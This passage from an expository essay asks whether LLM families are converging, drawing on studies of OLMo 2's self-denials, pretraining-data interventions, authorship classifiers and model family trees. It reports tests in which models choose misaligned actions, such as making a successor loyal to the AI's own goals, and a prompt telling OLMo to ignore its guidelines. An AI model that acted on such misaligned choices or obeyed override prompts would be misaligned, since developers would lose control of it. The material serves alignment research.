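Šekrst also counted phrases in Dolma, another Allen Institute corpus, which she used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | OLMo 2's SFT data | OLMo 2's preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
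| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the SFT data, although Dolma is about 4,000 times as large. The phrase therefore makes up a far larger share of the SFT data, where it recurs in the answers that the model learns to imitate.

The model's behaviour changed at the same point. The next table covers OLMo from the end of pretraining to the finished assistant. The last two rows show how it answered ten direct questions, most of them about inner states such as consciousness, pain and enjoyment.

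| Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" | 0.1% | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| Continuations written as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Direct questions: "yes" | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Direct questions: "no" | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |

SFT taught the model to speak as an AI, and DPO then halved the share of questions it answered "yes". The base model's figures in the last two rows are less meaningful because the scoring counted common words such as "no" wherever they appeared. The final stage also included reinforcement learning, which Šekrst could not test separately.

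Part of the change depended on the chat format, the invisible markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst gave the finished assistant the same prompts as plain text, it wrote as an AI in only 5.2% of continuations, and "yes" answers to direct questions rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. Plain text is unusual input for a chat model, so this test may exaggerate the format's effect. Still, a denial the model had absorbed from ordinary web pages should not depend so much on markers that those pages don't contain.

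Šekrst concludes that SFT, with about 0.65 billion tokens, did what four trillion tokens of pretraining had not. This is strong evidence about OLMo 2 but a weaker test of the web's effect on models. Pythia and OLMo differ in size and in much of their training data, as well as in date. Both models are tiny by current standards, and Šekrst warns that Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's real corpus. Most of OLMo 2's web text came from DCLM, a set of Common Crawl pages from before 2023, so the model may have trained on very little chatbot prose. A base model trained on the web of 2026 could behave differently.

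A model can also pick up a habit in post-training that began with another developer's model. "As an AI language model" was a stock phrase of the early ChatGPT, so OpenAI's models probably wrote some of the examples from which OLMo learned it. If so, OLMo's denials resemble ChatGPT's because of distillation.

Developers can also choose a different self-description for their models. Šekrst notes that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude's behavior calls for uncertainty about consciousness rather than assertion or denial. The Allen Institute gave OLMo no such instruction, and only 12 of the finished assistant's 1,250 continuations expressed uncertainty in the part stored in Šekrst's archive. Model families could therefore come to describe themselves differently on this subject if their developers adopt different policies, however many old ChatGPT denials remain online.

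Comparisons between families also depend on the exact question. OLMo's finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to "Are you conscious?" But when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. In 24 of 25 diary entries written "as yourself", it described a human day, with details such as a walk by a river. Two models that both deny being conscious when asked directly could answer the other two prompts quite differently.

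### Changing what a corpus says about AI

Experiments that change the pretraining text can show directly whether that text affects an assistant. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion tokens of longer, better-quality text. One model received the text unchanged. For another, they used a list of terms to remove most material about AI, along with passages about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. Two more models received the unchanged text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

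The team then asked each model to act as an AI assistant in a series of situations and choose between two actions. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action, the one that went against human intentions. The added documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions.

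| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover and persisted after post-training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good behaviour added chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model with unchanged text. The effect of adding bad behaviour did not last. After post-training, the model with bad behaviour added chose the misaligned action less often than the model with unchanged text.

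A small amount of text can therefore change how a model predicts that an AI will act. But the added documents were far more concentrated than anything on the web, with about 2,800 for each article question. The comparison between unchanged and filtered text is a better guide to the web's actual effect, and it showed a gap of 14 to 18 percentage points. The team trained only one model of each kind, so some of this may be chance.

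The filtered text was also mostly human writing about AI, since the main corpus was again DCLM. If such writing makes rival models alike, it does so because they train on the same human text, without any model learning from another's output.

Tice and colleagues did not cover names or denials of feelings in their main tests, but they have released their models, so other researchers could ask the filtered and unfiltered versions who made them and whether they are conscious. Comparing the answers would show how much ordinary writing about AI contributes to them.

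Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) went further and gave the model a character to learn. They took about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus and had a Qwen model insert a short first-person comment into each, judging the text by a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pretraining, only near the end, at both points or not at all, and then gave all of them the same post-training.

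Models trained on the comments from the start followed the written values best. When the researchers ranked 16 values by the models' choices in moral dilemmas, these models put truthfulness and justice first, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Their rankings also correlated strongly with those of leading commercial models. Different developers' models could therefore end up with similar values because the developers work from similar principles. However, a Qwen model wrote the comments, so some of the similarity may have come from Qwen.

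The two studies' results on timing differ. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only near the end of pretraining barely changed the models' values, though they made the models harder to trick into answering harmful requests. In the Tice experiments, documents added only in the final 1% of base training worked nearly as well as documents added throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% with the late documents and 13.2% with documents added throughout. The difference between the studies may come from the kind of text, since Tice and colleagues added descriptions of situations close to those in the test. If late text can have this much effect, the text a developer selects for the end of pretraining may matter more than the average share of AI text in its corpus.

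Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character in the comments. To make the connection as easy as possible, they had begun each comment with the same marker that later introduced the assistant's turns. ChatGPT answers on ordinary web pages have no such marker. A base model may learn to imitate ChatGPT from them, as OLMo learned to write chatbot characters in stories, but the developer's post-training can still give the finished assistant a different character.

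## Telling model families apart by their writing

A developer can use a few hundred training examples to correct the name a model calls itself, but the model's writing habits appear in everything it writes. Researchers look for these habits with a classifier, a program that predicts which model wrote a text. In most tests, classifiers do far better than chance, even on models whose answers are very similar on average. They could not do this if rival models had become indistinguishable.

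### What a classifier can recognise

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 answers per assistant to predict which assistant wrote each one. On the remaining answers, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test with four small open assistants, a classifier trained on answers to one collection of prompts was at least 88% accurate on answers to three others, so it was not relying only on how the assistants handle particular topics.

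To find out which features of the writing distinguished the models, the researchers altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They did the same for four base models, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Five assistants | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
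| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify which model wrote most answers, even when the words are shuffled to destroy the grammar. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Claude also used common words such as "the" and "of" less often than the other assistants. ChatGPT tended to add headings and bold key points, while Claude used plainer lists. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that models differ greatly in their stock openings.

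The assistants also differed in content. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, translations and summaries, which should have removed much of each assistant's own wording. Accuracy stayed above 91% for paraphrases and translations, but these probably kept some of the original layout and level of detail. One-paragraph summaries lose most of both, and accuracy on them was 58.1%, 39 points lower than on the original responses. That is still nearly three times what guessing would score, so the assistants must differ somewhat in what they include. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to compare the responses, it described ChatGPT as giving more background and explanation and Claude as keeping to the essential points.

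Model families also differ in what they write about when they choose their own subject. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's models wrote almost no fiction or other creative work, while Qwen's produced many multiple-choice exam questions. A simple classifier identified the right family for 80.4% of the texts but the right model for only 49.6%.

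Models in the same family often share writing habits, but not always. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) studied earlier models by counting short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech. Meta's LLaMA models used parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in similar proportions regardless of size, while models from the BigScience project differed markedly from each other. Training a model for chat also changed these proportions, so a developer can alter a family's writing habits without changing the model's design.

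### How very similar models can be easy to identify

A classifier can succeed by combining many small differences, each of little use alone. Suppose there are 200 independent cues, such as a particular linking word or a heading, and each appears in 55% of model A's texts and 45% of model B's. Someone who checks only one cue, and guesses A if it is there and B if it isn't, will be right 55% of the time.

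A text by A contains 110 of the 200 cues on average, and a text by B contains 90. The number varies from text to text, with a standard deviation of:

√(200 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 7.0

The best rule is to guess A if a text has more than 100 cues and B if it has fewer. This cut-off is 10 cues, or about 1.42 standard deviations, from each model's average. If the counts are normally distributed, the guess is right about 92% of the time.

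Yet texts by the two models are almost as similar to each other as texts by the same model are. For any one cue, two texts by A match (both have it or both lack it) with a probability of 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. A text by A and a text by B match with a probability of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%. Over 200 cues, that averages 101 matches for two texts by A and 99 for a text by each model. A score based on average similarity would hardly register the difference, but a classifier can use it because it has learned which model uses each cue more often.

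Real cues are not independent, since a model that uses many headings probably uses a lot of bold text too. If the 200 cues formed 40 groups of five, and the cues within each group always appeared together, they would be only as informative as 40 independent cues, and accuracy would fall to about 74%.

Models can also remain easy to tell apart while they converge. If each of 1,000 independent cues appeared in 55% of one model's texts and 45% of another's, a classifier would identify the right model 99.9% of the time. If the models then moved halfway towards each other, to 52.5% and 47.5%, it would still be right about 94% of the time. A classifier can therefore succeed even when models are converging or are already very similar on average.

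### Identifying a model from short answers

The one-word census is a real example of both. Most models name the same tree and the same flower, but Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used their answers to tell 94 of them apart. Parikh built a profile of each model from six of its eight answers to each question and used the other two as a test. The method estimates how likely each candidate model was to give a particular answer:

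probability = (times the model gave this answer + 0.1) / (its answers in the profile + 0.1 × V)

V is the number of distinct answers to the question across all the models, plus one. Each candidate's overall score is the product of its probabilities across questions, and the method picks the candidate with the highest score.

Asked to name a smell, most models say "lavender", but one might always say "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. If V is 20, a model that said "petrichor" all six times has a probability of 6.1/8, or 0.76, of saying it again, while a model that never said it has a probability of 0.1/8, or 0.0125. A single "petrichor" therefore makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second to be the source.

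| Questions, one answer each | Right model named |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

Random guessing would score 1.1%. A simpler method that compared the answers only with each model's most common answers scored 76% with 40 questions, so the answers a model gives only occasionally also help tell models apart.

Models can also be identified by the numbers they generate. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a classifier that picked the right model out of 51 in 92.7% of cases, from one reply containing 294 whole numbers. Bruckner also used his one-word questions to check whether a service was running the model it advertised. He set the threshold so that the check rejected genuine models at the same rate as it accepted substitutes. That rate was 23.3% with one question in one language and 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language.

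All these methods recognise a model by comparing it with a record of the same model, which is easier than recognising the family of a model with no record. When Bruckner tested for family resemblance, leaving out the model's own record, the test was right far less often. Parikh could identify individual models easily, although related models shared few rare answers, because a model repeats its own unusual answers much more reliably than its relatives do.

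### Recognising current models

Newer evidence shows that some families keep a recognisable style from one release to the next. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed five leading models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without giving them a list of candidates or training them for the task.

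Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 97.8%, and did well even on texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were released after it. It can't have learned those models' habits from their output, so it must have recognised something they share with their predecessors. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 58.8% on the same three developers.

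The models also had to explain their answers. According to their explanations, GPT hedges its claims, often uses aphorisms and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude has a dry wit, treats opposing views charitably and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini overuses adjectives and clichés, and invents sources and quotations in news articles. The strongest models gave largely the same descriptions.

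They did much worse on the other eight developers, which include Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI. Fable 5.2 named the right developer for only 35.1% of these developers' texts and often named Anthropic or OpenAI instead. It was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI. Some of its near-perfect score on the leading developers therefore comes from naming them so often.

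Moonshot's Kimi models changed most. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot, but none of K3's. The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude, and did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen 3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

A model that doesn't recognise a text may name a famous developer, as models do when pressed to name their own maker. Desai and colleagues found that this explained most of the cases in which models credited other open models' texts to Claude, because their explanations cited few of Claude's usual traits. The exceptions were K3 and GLM-5.3, whose texts shared Claude's dry wit and some of its habits of structure and punctuation. A separate statistical comparison of style, which didn't depend on the models' guesses, found the same shifts.

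Desai and colleagues consider these results consistent with reports of distillation. Anthropic has accused Zhipu and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Exposure to AI text on the web does less to explain why K3 and GLM-5.3 resemble Claude, because it would more likely pull models towards GPT. For the models that resemble GPT, web exposure and distillation both remain possible explanations.

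Sun and colleagues showed that training on another model's answers can transfer its style. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would score 50%). They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The examples used in supervised fine-tuning can therefore largely determine a model's recognisable style, whichever company built the base model. But these examples were all written by models, so the experiments do not show what a small share of AI text in pretraining would do.

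### Whether families are becoming harder to tell apart

The most direct measurement of a trend comes from *Beyond Via*, by Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026). They had models from four families polish 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from before ChatGPT. They then trained classifiers to tell the families apart, first with older models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) and then with newer ones (GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The table gives accuracy averaged over two prompts and three types of classifier.

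| Families compared | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 74% | 62% |
| DeepSeek and Claude | 89% | 67% |
| GPT and Claude | 93% | 84% |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 85% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 86% | 83% |
| GPT and Gemini | 90% | 91% |
| DeepSeek and Gemini | 73% | 83% |

When classifiers had to tell all four families apart, accuracy fell for every combination of prompt and classifier. Geng and colleagues suggest that this may indicate homogenisation. But the three large falls between pairs all involve Claude, while GPT and Gemini stayed as distinct as before and DeepSeek and Gemini became easier to tell apart. If AI text on the web were making all the families write alike, every pair should have become harder to tell apart. The results look more like a change in Claude's small models, combined with a convergence specific to DeepSeek and Claude.

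Polishing an abstract also leaves little room for a model's own style. The newer models generally kept more of the original wording, which would make their versions more alike even if their styles had not converged. The older group also mixes models released years apart, such as GPT-3.5 in 2022 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025.

Another 2026 study, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models picked out from web pages with those that human readers had highlighted. Agreement between models rose across generations, slightly faster than their agreement with readers. In some cases, a leading model's choices were closer to those of a rival company's model than to those of its own predecessor. These findings concern judgement about content, and models that select the same sentences could still write about them in different styles.

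The high scores of Desai and colleagues don't show that families are becoming easier to identify either. Their 99.8% can't be compared with the 97.1% of Sun and colleagues, because the two studies used different models and methods, and Desai and colleagues' texts were often around a thousand words or longer.

Repeating the same classifier test on successive releases, with the same prompts, text lengths and amount of training data each time, would settle the question. Researchers would need to train a new classifier for each generation, because an old one might fail only because a family's writing style had changed. They would also need to compare models of similar size and use texts short enough to keep accuracy well below 100%, since even a large convergence could go unnoticed if accuracy were close to 100%. Repeating the test on base models would help to separate the effect of AI text on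 the web from the effect of post-training.

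## Whether model families are distinct kinds

Classifiers can tell most model families apart, but that does not make the families different kinds of thing. A collector can tell two print runs of a novel apart by the paper, yet both are the same book. Whether GPT, Claude and Qwen are three kinds of model or three versions of one kind depends on what makes a group a kind, which biologists and philosophers have disputed for decades. The question matters in practice because people often have one company's model check another's work, assuming that different families make different mistakes.

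### Three accounts of a kind

One account groups things by overall resemblance. In the 1960s the biologists Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath turned this into a procedure of measuring as many traits as possible, weighting them equally, and grouping the most similar organisms. The result depends on which traits the researcher measures. GPT, Claude and Qwen would probably form one group if the researcher compared the themes of their answers, since Qiu and colleagues found that rival models share much of their content. Comparing their stock closing phrases would probably separate all three. Grouping by resemblance can also separate models from the same family, such as the two DeepSeek models that share a base model but often give different one-word answers.

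Another account relies on common descent. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is an individual, like a single organism or company, rather than a class of similar things. Its name is then a proper name, it has no defining properties, and organisms are parts of it rather than examples. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), treating a species as a lineage with a beginning and an end. On this view, a bird identical to the dodo that evolved from a living pigeon would not be a dodo, because it would not belong to the dodo's lineage.

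On this view, "GPT" names a line of models that OpenAI began in 2018, and no list of traits defines it. A rival's model that wrote exactly like Claude would still not be Claude. Strictly speaking, the view makes families distinct lineages rather than distinct kinds, because it treats each family as an individual, and an individual is not a kind.

The philosopher Richard Boyd wanted species to count as kinds without requiring a trait that every member has. He proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that often occur together because something keeps them together. He called this a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, a body's ability to keep its temperature and chemistry steady. Tigers usually have stripes because they interbreed and share ancestors, but a tiger born without stripes still belongs to the species.

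Philosophers disagree about what holds a kind's properties together. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes Hilary Kornblith's reading, in which the properties themselves maintain and reinforce each other even when their surroundings change. Magnus argues that the popular version of the theory differs from Boyd's own, which also allows an underlying cause to maintain the cluster.

Model families fit Boyd's version better than Kornblith's. If Claude's dry wit and its use of plain lists go together, it is because Anthropic trained both into the same models, not because one causes the other. OpenAI and Alibaba likewise shape the traits of GPT and Qwen with their own data, example answers and policies. But all three companies also train on human web text and reward answers that raters like, and these shared causes hold together a larger cluster of traits common to assistants. Boyd's account therefore allows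 both a general kind and narrower kinds within it.

### What a new release inherits

Descent is usually harder to define for a language model than for an organism, because an organism gets its genes from its parents, while a new model can inherit from an older one in several ways.

| What the developer reuses | Example | Who else could inherit it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the model's internal numbers | DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on one base model | Anyone, if the developer publishes them |
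| Data | Alibaba pretrained Qwen2 partly on text by earlier Qwen models | Anyone who collects the older model's answers |
| Methods | The Allen Institute used its Tülu 3 recipe on two different base models | Anyone who reads the published recipe |

If only weights count as descent, model families don't match company names. Nvidia built Nemotron from Llama 3.3, so it would be a Llama, and any GPT model that OpenAI pretrained from scratch would start a new family. Outsiders usually can't tell which releases of GPT or Claude reuse weights, so they couldn't trace descent in either family. They can trace more of it in Qwen because Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models.

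If training data also count as ancestry, a model trained on a rival's answers has ancestors in two families. Kimi K3, whose texts other models mostly mistake for Claude's, would descend partly from Claude if Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Nearly every recent model would also descend slightly from ChatGPT, through ChatGPT text on the web. If shared training methods counted too, almost all assistants would be related, since developers read each other's papers.

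Ghiselin wrote that species are to evolutionary theory as firms are to economic theory, and a firm can replace its staff, buildings and products and remain the same firm. A model family could likewise be all the models one developer releases under one name, which is roughly how people already use the term. On this definition, membership doesn't depend on how a model was trained, so a user can learn from the name alone who made the model but little about how it behaves.

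### Genes and grammar that cross between lineages

Bacteria pose a similar problem for biologists. A bacterium inherits most of its genes from its parent cell but can also acquire genes from unrelated bacteria through viruses, small rings of DNA called plasmids, or loose DNA in its surroundings. Antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. In 1998 Jeffrey Lawrence and Howard Ochman estimated that one strain of *E. coli* had acquired 755 of its 4,288 genes, about 18%, from outside its lineage since that lineage split from *Salmonella*'s about 100 million years ago.

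Biologists have several ways to recognise such genes. A recently acquired gene may have an unusual mix of the four DNA letters, or be absent from the bacterium's closest relatives. A more general test is to build a separate family tree from each gene. If most genes place a bacterium next to one species and a few place it next to another, it probably acquired those few later.

In *Phylogenetic Classification and the Universal Tree* (1999), the biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued that better methods would not find the one true tree of life, because gene transfer was too common for life's history to have the form of a tree. In 2006 a team led by Francesca Ciccarelli nevertheless built a detailed tree of 191 species from 31 genes that all of them had. Tal Dagan and William Martin replied that 31 genes are only about 1% of an average bacterium's genome, so the tree left out most of the genome's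 history. In 2009 Pere Puigbò, Yuri Wolf and Eugene Koonin compared nearly 7,000 gene trees. They found much disagreement among them, but the trees for about 100 genes that almost all the species had tended towards a common pattern. Many biologists would now accept that a tree can describe the descent of a small core of genes, but they still disagree about whether that makes it the tree of life.

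Linguists have long studied how languages borrow from each other. Romanian descends from Latin, Bulgarian and Macedonian are Slavic, and Albanian and Greek each form their own branch of the Indo-European languages. After centuries of contact in the Balkans, these languages share grammatical features that their relatives elsewhere mostly lack. They use the infinitive little or not at all, so speakers say something like "I want that I go". All except Greek attach "the" to the end of the noun. Linguists call such a group a *Sprachbund*, or language area, but they still classify Romanian with Italian and French.

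Linguists can tell inherited words from borrowed ones because inherited words differ between related languages in regular ways. Where Latin has a p at the start of a word, English often has an f, as in *pater* and "father" or *piscis* and "fish". "Paternal" has kept its p, which marks it as a later borrowing. Linguists also give more weight to basic vocabulary and word endings, which people borrow less readily than technical terms. Features common to languages all over the world are poor evidence of descent.

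A language can also borrow a pattern and build it from its own material. Romanian and Bulgarian both put "the" at the end of a word, but the Romanian ending comes from a Latin word for "that" and the Bulgarian ending from a Slavic one. Models that write about the same themes in different words are similar, but their shared themes could also come from the human text they all trained on. Linguists likewise have to rule out common ancestry before they call a feature borrowed.

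Parikh's search for family resemblance followed much the same logic, ignoring the most common answers and giving rare ones more weight. But rare answers are less reliable evidence of kinship between models than basic vocabulary is between languages, because a developer can retrain a model or teach it a rival's rare answers in a few weeks, faster than anyone could replace a language's words for "father" and "fish".

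### Family trees from model output

Several researchers have tried to reconstruct the descent of models from their answers. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics. They cut off lines of mathematics or code partway through and had each model continue them. A passage played the part of a gene, and the first four characters of the continuation played the part of one variant of that gene. They listed how often each model chose each continuation, calculated the cosine similarity between every two models' lists, and converted it into a distance:

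distance = −log(similarity)

Based on tests of five small models, the researchers chose to use 128 passages with 32 attempts at each. They built a tree from the distances using neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics that adds branches step by step in a way meant to keep the tree short.

The method correctly reconstructed the branching among five Mistral derivatives whose makers had published their history. With code instead of mathematics, it found the same branches but misplaced the starting point. In a larger tree of 111 open models and 14 from OpenAI, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups.

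However, Falcon, Meta's OPT, Pythia and some GPT-3 models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models each trained on a version of Common Crawl, and suggest that GPT-3 did too. OPT, Pythia and the original GPT-3 trained on text that predates ChatGPT, so chatbot answers on the web can't explain their similarity. Models from separate developers can look related simply because they trained on similar human text.

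Later trees also recovered some of the known history. *LLM DNA* (2025) built one from a different measure of how models behave. The tree used no release dates, but it generally put older models before newer ones and connected Llama 2 to Llama 3. The Qwen and Gemma branches were longer than Llama's, which suggests Alibaba and Google changed their models more between releases than Meta did.

Bruckner built a tree of models from their one-word answers and found that families were recognisable among nearest neighbours but not in larger groups. The nearest neighbour came from the same family for 90% of GPT models, 73% of Qwen models and 58% of Claude models. When he cut the tree into as many groups as there were family labels, the groups matched the families hardly better than chance, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some mismatch was inevitable because one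 label, "other", covered 17 models from unrelated developers, but the score should have been much higher if GPT, Claude and Qwen each formed a separate branch.

All these trees can show the wrong ancestry when a model has learned answers from another developer's model. Suppose models A1 and B come from different developers and give the same answer to 50 of 100 prompts. A1's developer builds A2 from A1's weights, and at first the two give the same answers. The developer then trains A2 on B's answers, which A2 adopts on 30 of the 50 prompts where A1 and B differ. A2 now matches A1 on 70 prompts and B on 80. A method that joins the most similar models first would pair A2 with B, although A2 was built from A1.

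Biologists look for genes that have passed between lineages by comparing trees built from different genes. Researchers could likewise build separate trees of language models from their one-word answers, refusals, layout and mathematical mistakes. If a model appeared in a rival's family only on the layout tree, its developer had probably copied or retrained the layout. If it appeared there on every tree, the rival's influence would be much broader, or the two models might share a base model.

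Similarity also doesn't show which of two models came first, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) looked for a directional signal. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and models built from that model inherit some of the increase. If model B retains A's gains on summarising examples and has also improved on translation examples, B is more likely to be A's child than its parent.

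The researchers tested this on 25 small family trees of models they had made, most containing seven models. Using the original training examples, their main method identified the right parent for 74% of models. A method based on output similarity identified 62%, and guessing would get about 17%. With other examples of the same tasks, the two methods' figures fell to 56% and 51%. When Ogawa and colleagues compared the models' weights directly, they found every link between parent and child but could not tell which model was the parent. Weights are therefore much better evidence of descent than answers, but the weights of GPT and Claude are secret.

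These tests were also easier than tracing real families. The researchers specified which model was at the root, included every model in the tree and supplied a list of all the training tasks. They left out merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents. A tree with one parent per model also can't show that a developer trained a model on a rival's answers.

### Families as lineages

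The case for treating families as distinct by descent is that becoming more alike doesn't change their origins. GPT and Qwen still come from different developers, however similar web text or distillation makes them, just as Romanian still comes from Latin despite its borrowings from other languages. Descent also matters for practical reasons. A licence on a base model can bind anyone who builds on it. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, work better on a fine-tuned model if the attacker developed them on its base model rather than an unrelated one. Someone who knows that two products share weights therefore has reason to expect some of the same weaknesses.

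Defining a model family by lineage still works when a developer changes the family's traits in one release, because the definition doesn't depend on traits. DeepSeek V3.2 belongs to the same lineage as V3-0324 regardless of which words it uses most often. But for the same reason, knowing a model's lineage doesn't guarantee anything about its traits. If OpenAI pretrained a new GPT from scratch, with new data and a new style, the lineage would continue in name, but most of what users knew about it would be out of date.

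Heavy borrowing also weakens the position. If a developer trained its own base model on a rival's answers until it wrote, refused and reasoned like the rival's model, its descent by weights would still be clear. But that descent would explain as little of its behaviour as Ciccarelli's 31 genes explain of a bacterium's.

### One kind with local varieties

On another view, assistants form a single kind, and GPT, Claude and Qwen are varieties of it, like dialects of a language. Boyd's account supports this view if the causes common to all developers shape the models more than the causes specific to each. The common causes seem to matter more for one-word answers, since most models choose the same tree and flower. Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests also fit, because models from seven developers gave answers that were much more alike than people's.

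The position is weaker for refusals, because some assistants refuse several times as many harmless prompts as others. To anyone choosing a model for a clinic or a school, that difference matters more than a shared preference for oak trees. The varieties are also less stable than dialects, since GPT's refusals came to read much more like Claude's within two years.

The one-release objection is a bigger problem here than it is for lineages, because this position makes a claim about traits. Boyd's theory allows exceptions, so an assistant with unusual habits can still belong to the kind. A kind can also change over time. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* argues that species can be natural kinds even though they evolve. But one company can move its model out of the cluster by choosing a different training recipe, so the cluster lasts only while developers keep making similar choices.

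If something like homeostasis is at work, models that leave the cluster should drift back, as body temperature returns to normal after a fever. DeepSeek's models did. V3.2 gave unusual one-word answers, but V4 Pro's were close to the ordinary again. Several recent Claude models have moved away from the common answers and not yet returned. With so few cases, it is too early to say that anything like homeostasis is at work.

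### Grouping models by their mistakes

A cook counts the tomato as a vegetable and a botanist counts it as a fruit, and both are right. *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon, 2014) objects that Boyd's theory neglects many of the kinds scientists use. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* proposes judging a grouping partly by the aims it serves and how well it serves them. A lawyer checking a model's licence should group models by weights, and a regulator deciding whom to hold responsible should group them by developer. Someone who wants independent opinions needs models that make different mistakes, and researchers have measured how well company and family names predict whether models do.

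Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, including to human experts answering independently.

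Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference to how often two models agreed. After adjusting for accuracy and, where known, features such as architecture, Kim and colleagues found that it raised agreement by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. By comparison, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often on the first leaderboard than two average models did.

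The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the agreement was presumably justified because the firms all used the same job description, but an applicant whom one model misjudged would often have done no better at other firms.

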